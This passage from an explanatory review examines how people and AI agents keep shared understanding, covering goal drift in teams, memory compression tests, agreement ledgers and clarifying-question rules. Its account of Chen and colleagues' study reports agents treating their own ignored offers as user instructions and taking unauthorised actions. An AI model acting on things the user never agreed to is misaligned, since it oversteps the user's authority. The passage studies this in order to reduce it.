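1. Build: the partners establish enough common ground to act, which may include noting where they disagree.
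2. Act: they use it, and their actions change the situation.
3. Drift: their interpretations move apart. This can be harmless or even productive, unless it leads them to incompatible actions.
4. Rebuild: they restore enough common ground for the next step.

The members of one team researching large biological datasets were rarely in the same place. They kept notes, definitions and earlier work in a shared store that their agents could read. Before an analysis, the agent asked them questions one at a time until they had settled the research question, the terms and the measures. Once, three colleagues gave three different answers to the same question. They had been working together without noticing the disagreement, and the question exposed it before the agent wrote code based on one person's answer.

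The team would gather around a session with the agent, argue, and agree on an answer while one person typed. Much of the argument never reached the prompt or the shared files, so the people could leave with an understanding that the agent lacked. Colleagues who took over the work later had a similar problem, because they received code and results but often not the reasons behind them.

Another team, which did machine-learning research, coordinated through weekly meetings, fortnightly reviews and quarterly goals. Between meetings, members believed they were pursuing the same objective but differed slightly over priorities or what would count as success, and they often discovered this only at the next meeting. Agents made these differences harder to manage by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

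In the last case, the authors' own team kept its goals, plans and meeting transcripts in a shared repository. Agents consulted the goal files first, but the team's intentions kept developing in meetings and while people worked on drafts. A goal file could be out of date while the current intention was somewhere in 186 meeting transcripts. Some goals also existed in several versions.

Even a well-written goal can go stale in this way. Before a meeting with an engineering group, the team wrote that they wanted to demonstrate their technology and explore working together. While that goal was current, one agent used it to draft a plan, and another used the plan to prepare a presentation. After the meeting, the wording was the same, but it only recorded what the team had wanted. An agent that found the file a month later would need to know the goal was out of date before using it.

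Lindley and colleagues therefore want systems to help people and agents judge whether a goal or plan is current or historical, whether later work has upheld or replaced it, and who accepts it. They warn against treating such statuses as fixed labels, because colleagues may disagree about whether a piece of evidence is verified.

They present the three cases as illustrations rather than as a test of their framework. The two outside studies involved only four and seven participants, AI tools helped with the analysis, and the authors may be too close to their own team to judge it well. Nobody measured how often drift happened or how much harm it did. The machine-learning team's misunderstandings between meetings could also have happened without any agents. The cases do show convincingly that drift can occur in teams that share nearly all their files and work hard to keep them in order.

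### What an agent's memory keeps

A long record of past conversations takes a lot of computation to process and may not fit into a model's context, so designers often compress it. *Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, January 2026) tested how much common ground remains after compression, using 400 questions about recorded conversations between pairs of people. Some pairs explored a set of rooms to try to find each other, and others compared two slightly different pictures. A typical question asks for the colour of the sofa in the room with the TV, when the conversation has mentioned several sofas. In a check of the questions, people answered 87.5 percent correctly.

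The researchers compared the full conversation with three compressed versions. One was a summary. Another cut the conversation into overlapping blocks of seven utterances and retrieved the three that best matched the question. The third consisted of structured notes, which listed each object with its properties, its relations to other objects and who had mentioned it, along with a log of events. These are the average scores of Llama 3.1, in its version with 8 billion parameters, across the four types of question:

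| What the model received | Finding each other | Comparing pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 34% | 31% |
| Structured notes | 31% | 17% |
| Summary | 24% | 18% |
| Three excerpts, matched by keywords | 21% | 5% |
| Three excerpts, matched by meaning | 15% | 3% |

Excerpts probably did badly because the answer often depends on connecting remarks from different parts of a conversation. One person mentions a sofa, and the TV in the same room comes up only later. The structured notes preserved these connections better, but they often merged the two pictures into one, losing the differences that the speakers were trying to find.

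The model got most questions wrong even with the full conversation, so compression was only part of the problem. Adding worked examples and advice to the prompt raised its accuracy in that condition to about 50 percent. Mohapatra and colleagues tested only open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models would probably do better.

They also tried training the model to take better notes by rewarding it when the notes led to a correct answer. For the conversations about rooms, accuracy fell from 31 to 21 percent. When the model could choose its own format for the notes, accuracy fell to 4 percent. The reward did not reliably favor good notes, because poor notes sometimes led to a right answer and good notes to a wrong one.

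An agent can also remember every fact about a user and still lose track of what the two of them agreed. For example, a user's dislike of sales calls doesn't authorise an assistant to decline them all. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested this distinction using scenarios in which a user either accepts or ignores an assistant's offer. In part of the study, they tested two complete personal agents with their own memory systems, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents stored an ignored offer, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86 to 100 percent of the time. An assistant could therefore mistake its own suggestion for the user's instruction weeks later.

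Adding information sometimes increased errors. With one memory system, including the text of the assistant's offers but not the user's responses made a model act on ignored offers 53 percent of the time, up from 26 percent. Memory systems also lost agreements at different stages. In one, 46 percent of errors occurred because the system hadn't recorded whether the user agreed. In another, 55 percent occurred because the system had recorded this but didn't retrieve it. When models had the full conversation, they made 71 percent of their errors even though the evidence was available.

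Agents also had difficulty when the user accepted an offer only for certain situations, because they had to act in one case and ask in another. The best combination of model and memory handled both cases correctly only 43 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues then added a ledger, which records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. The system uses fixed rules to check the ledger before any action with real consequences, and it can consult the original conversation for anything the ledger missed. With the full conversation available, the share of pairs in which a model both acted on the accepted offer and asked about the ignored one rose from 6 to 56 percent for DeepSeek and from 13 to 49 percent for Qwen. With the memory system LangMem, unauthorised actions fell from 30 to 9 percent for DeepSeek and from 44 to 8 percent for Qwen.

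Some of that improvement came from the rules rather than the ledger. In a comparison using another memory system, DeepSeek scored 27 percent with the rules and the original conversation but no ledger, and 44 percent with a ledger. The ledger made no significant difference for Qwen.

Real conversations are also less clear than these scenarios. In a large collection of ChatGPT logs, users didn't take up 24 percent of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41 percent only implicitly. The agents responded similarly to both. A ledger's accuracy depends on correctly interpreting a user's silence or change of subject.

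### What each remedy can catch

The ledger is one way to mark the status of an agreement. Teams can also ask checking questions, share a display, or follow a routine when one person hands work to another. These remedies take different amounts of effort and suit different failures.

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking question | Different readings of the next step | A difference that nobody suspects | An interruption each time |
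| Shared display | Visible changes and errors | Reasons and intentions | Everyone's attention |
| Status mark | Old goals and offers nobody accepted | A mark that is itself out of date | Upkeep |
| Handover routine | Reasons and open questions when people change | Drift between handovers | Time, often when people are busy |

In the helicopter example, a shared display would have shown the new pilot an empty road, but not why the drone was avoiding it. At a proper handover, the first pilot would have explained the reason. With a mark reading "until the helicopter leaves", the drone could have stopped avoiding the road once somebody reported the departure. It could also have asked whether the road was still closed before taking the detour.

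A machine that asks too many questions becomes annoying. Geib, George and colleagues (2022) try to avoid this in *An Integrated Architecture for Common Ground in Collaboration* by having the machine work out what it can from people's actions. In one of their search-and-rescue examples, a player asks someone to move the victim in Room 23, and another player picks the victim up. An assistant should conclude that the second player is carrying out the request, and offer directions instead of asking what the player is doing.

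Their program lists the plans that could explain what people have done and gives each a probability. It can then calculate how likely any statement about those plans is:

chance that a statement is true = total probability of the explanations in which it is true ÷ total probability of all the explanations

If the explanations in which the player is evacuating the victim have a total probability of 0.57, and the others total 0.03, the chance of an evacuation is 0.57 out of 0.60, or 95 percent. The program should ask only if the remaining doubt matters. Geib and colleagues demonstrated the idea on worked examples but didn't measure whether it helped a team.

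An agent can also use the rule that Subramonyam and colleagues suggest for clarifying questions, which weighs the expected harm against the burden of asking, to decide when to check an old instruction. The chance of a mistake then grows with time. Suppose that an instruction has a 5 percent chance of going out of date each hour. After eight hours, the chance that it is out of date is 34 percent (1 − 0.95⁸). If acting on it wrongly would waste ten seconds, the expected loss is about three seconds, so a five-second question isn't worth asking. But if the mistake would send an ambulance on a 20-minute detour, the expected loss is nearly seven minutes, and a question would be worthwhile even after one hour, when the expected loss is already a minute.

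Lindley and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They want systems to prompt a check at "consequential moments", when the status of a goal is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. Handovers are a clear example. But an agent must first suspect that the goal might be out of date, and an old goal file looks just like a new one. If the file included a date and a condition for expiry, the agent would have some reason to check.

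Shared displays help most when the important change is visible. In the block puzzle, for example, seeing the other partner's board helped pairs solve it. Displays are less suited to conveying reasons, and one display may not suit everyone. The National Academies committee points out that people in different military roles need different information, and that a team gains little when some members know something but the person who needs it doesn't. A display that shows everything to everyone could easily hide the one change that matters to the photographer.

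Written records take effort to keep up to date, and they can also make agents more expensive to run. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and others in which files of background information raised the expense without generally improving the agents' success. A team would therefore do better to record the few reasons someone will need later than to store every conversation. For the drone, "avoid the north road until the helicopter leaves" would be enough.

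Of the four remedies, status marks have the best direct evidence for keeping track of agreements over time, because Chen and colleagues compared the same agents with and without them. Even with the marks, the agents failed about half the time, and the tests used simulated conversations with one user. The scientific team's troubles show why handover routines might help, but these have the least direct evidence because nobody tried one and measured the result.

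No recent military or emergency-response trial seems to have measured any of these remedies in a team with an AI member. The simulated drone task would be a good place to start. Researchers could use a current model as the pilot, cancel a goal during a mission, and replace the navigator halfway through. They would give different teams different remedies and mainly measure how long each team kept acting on the cancelled goal. Some goals should stay in force, because otherwise a team that kept stopping to check everything would look best.
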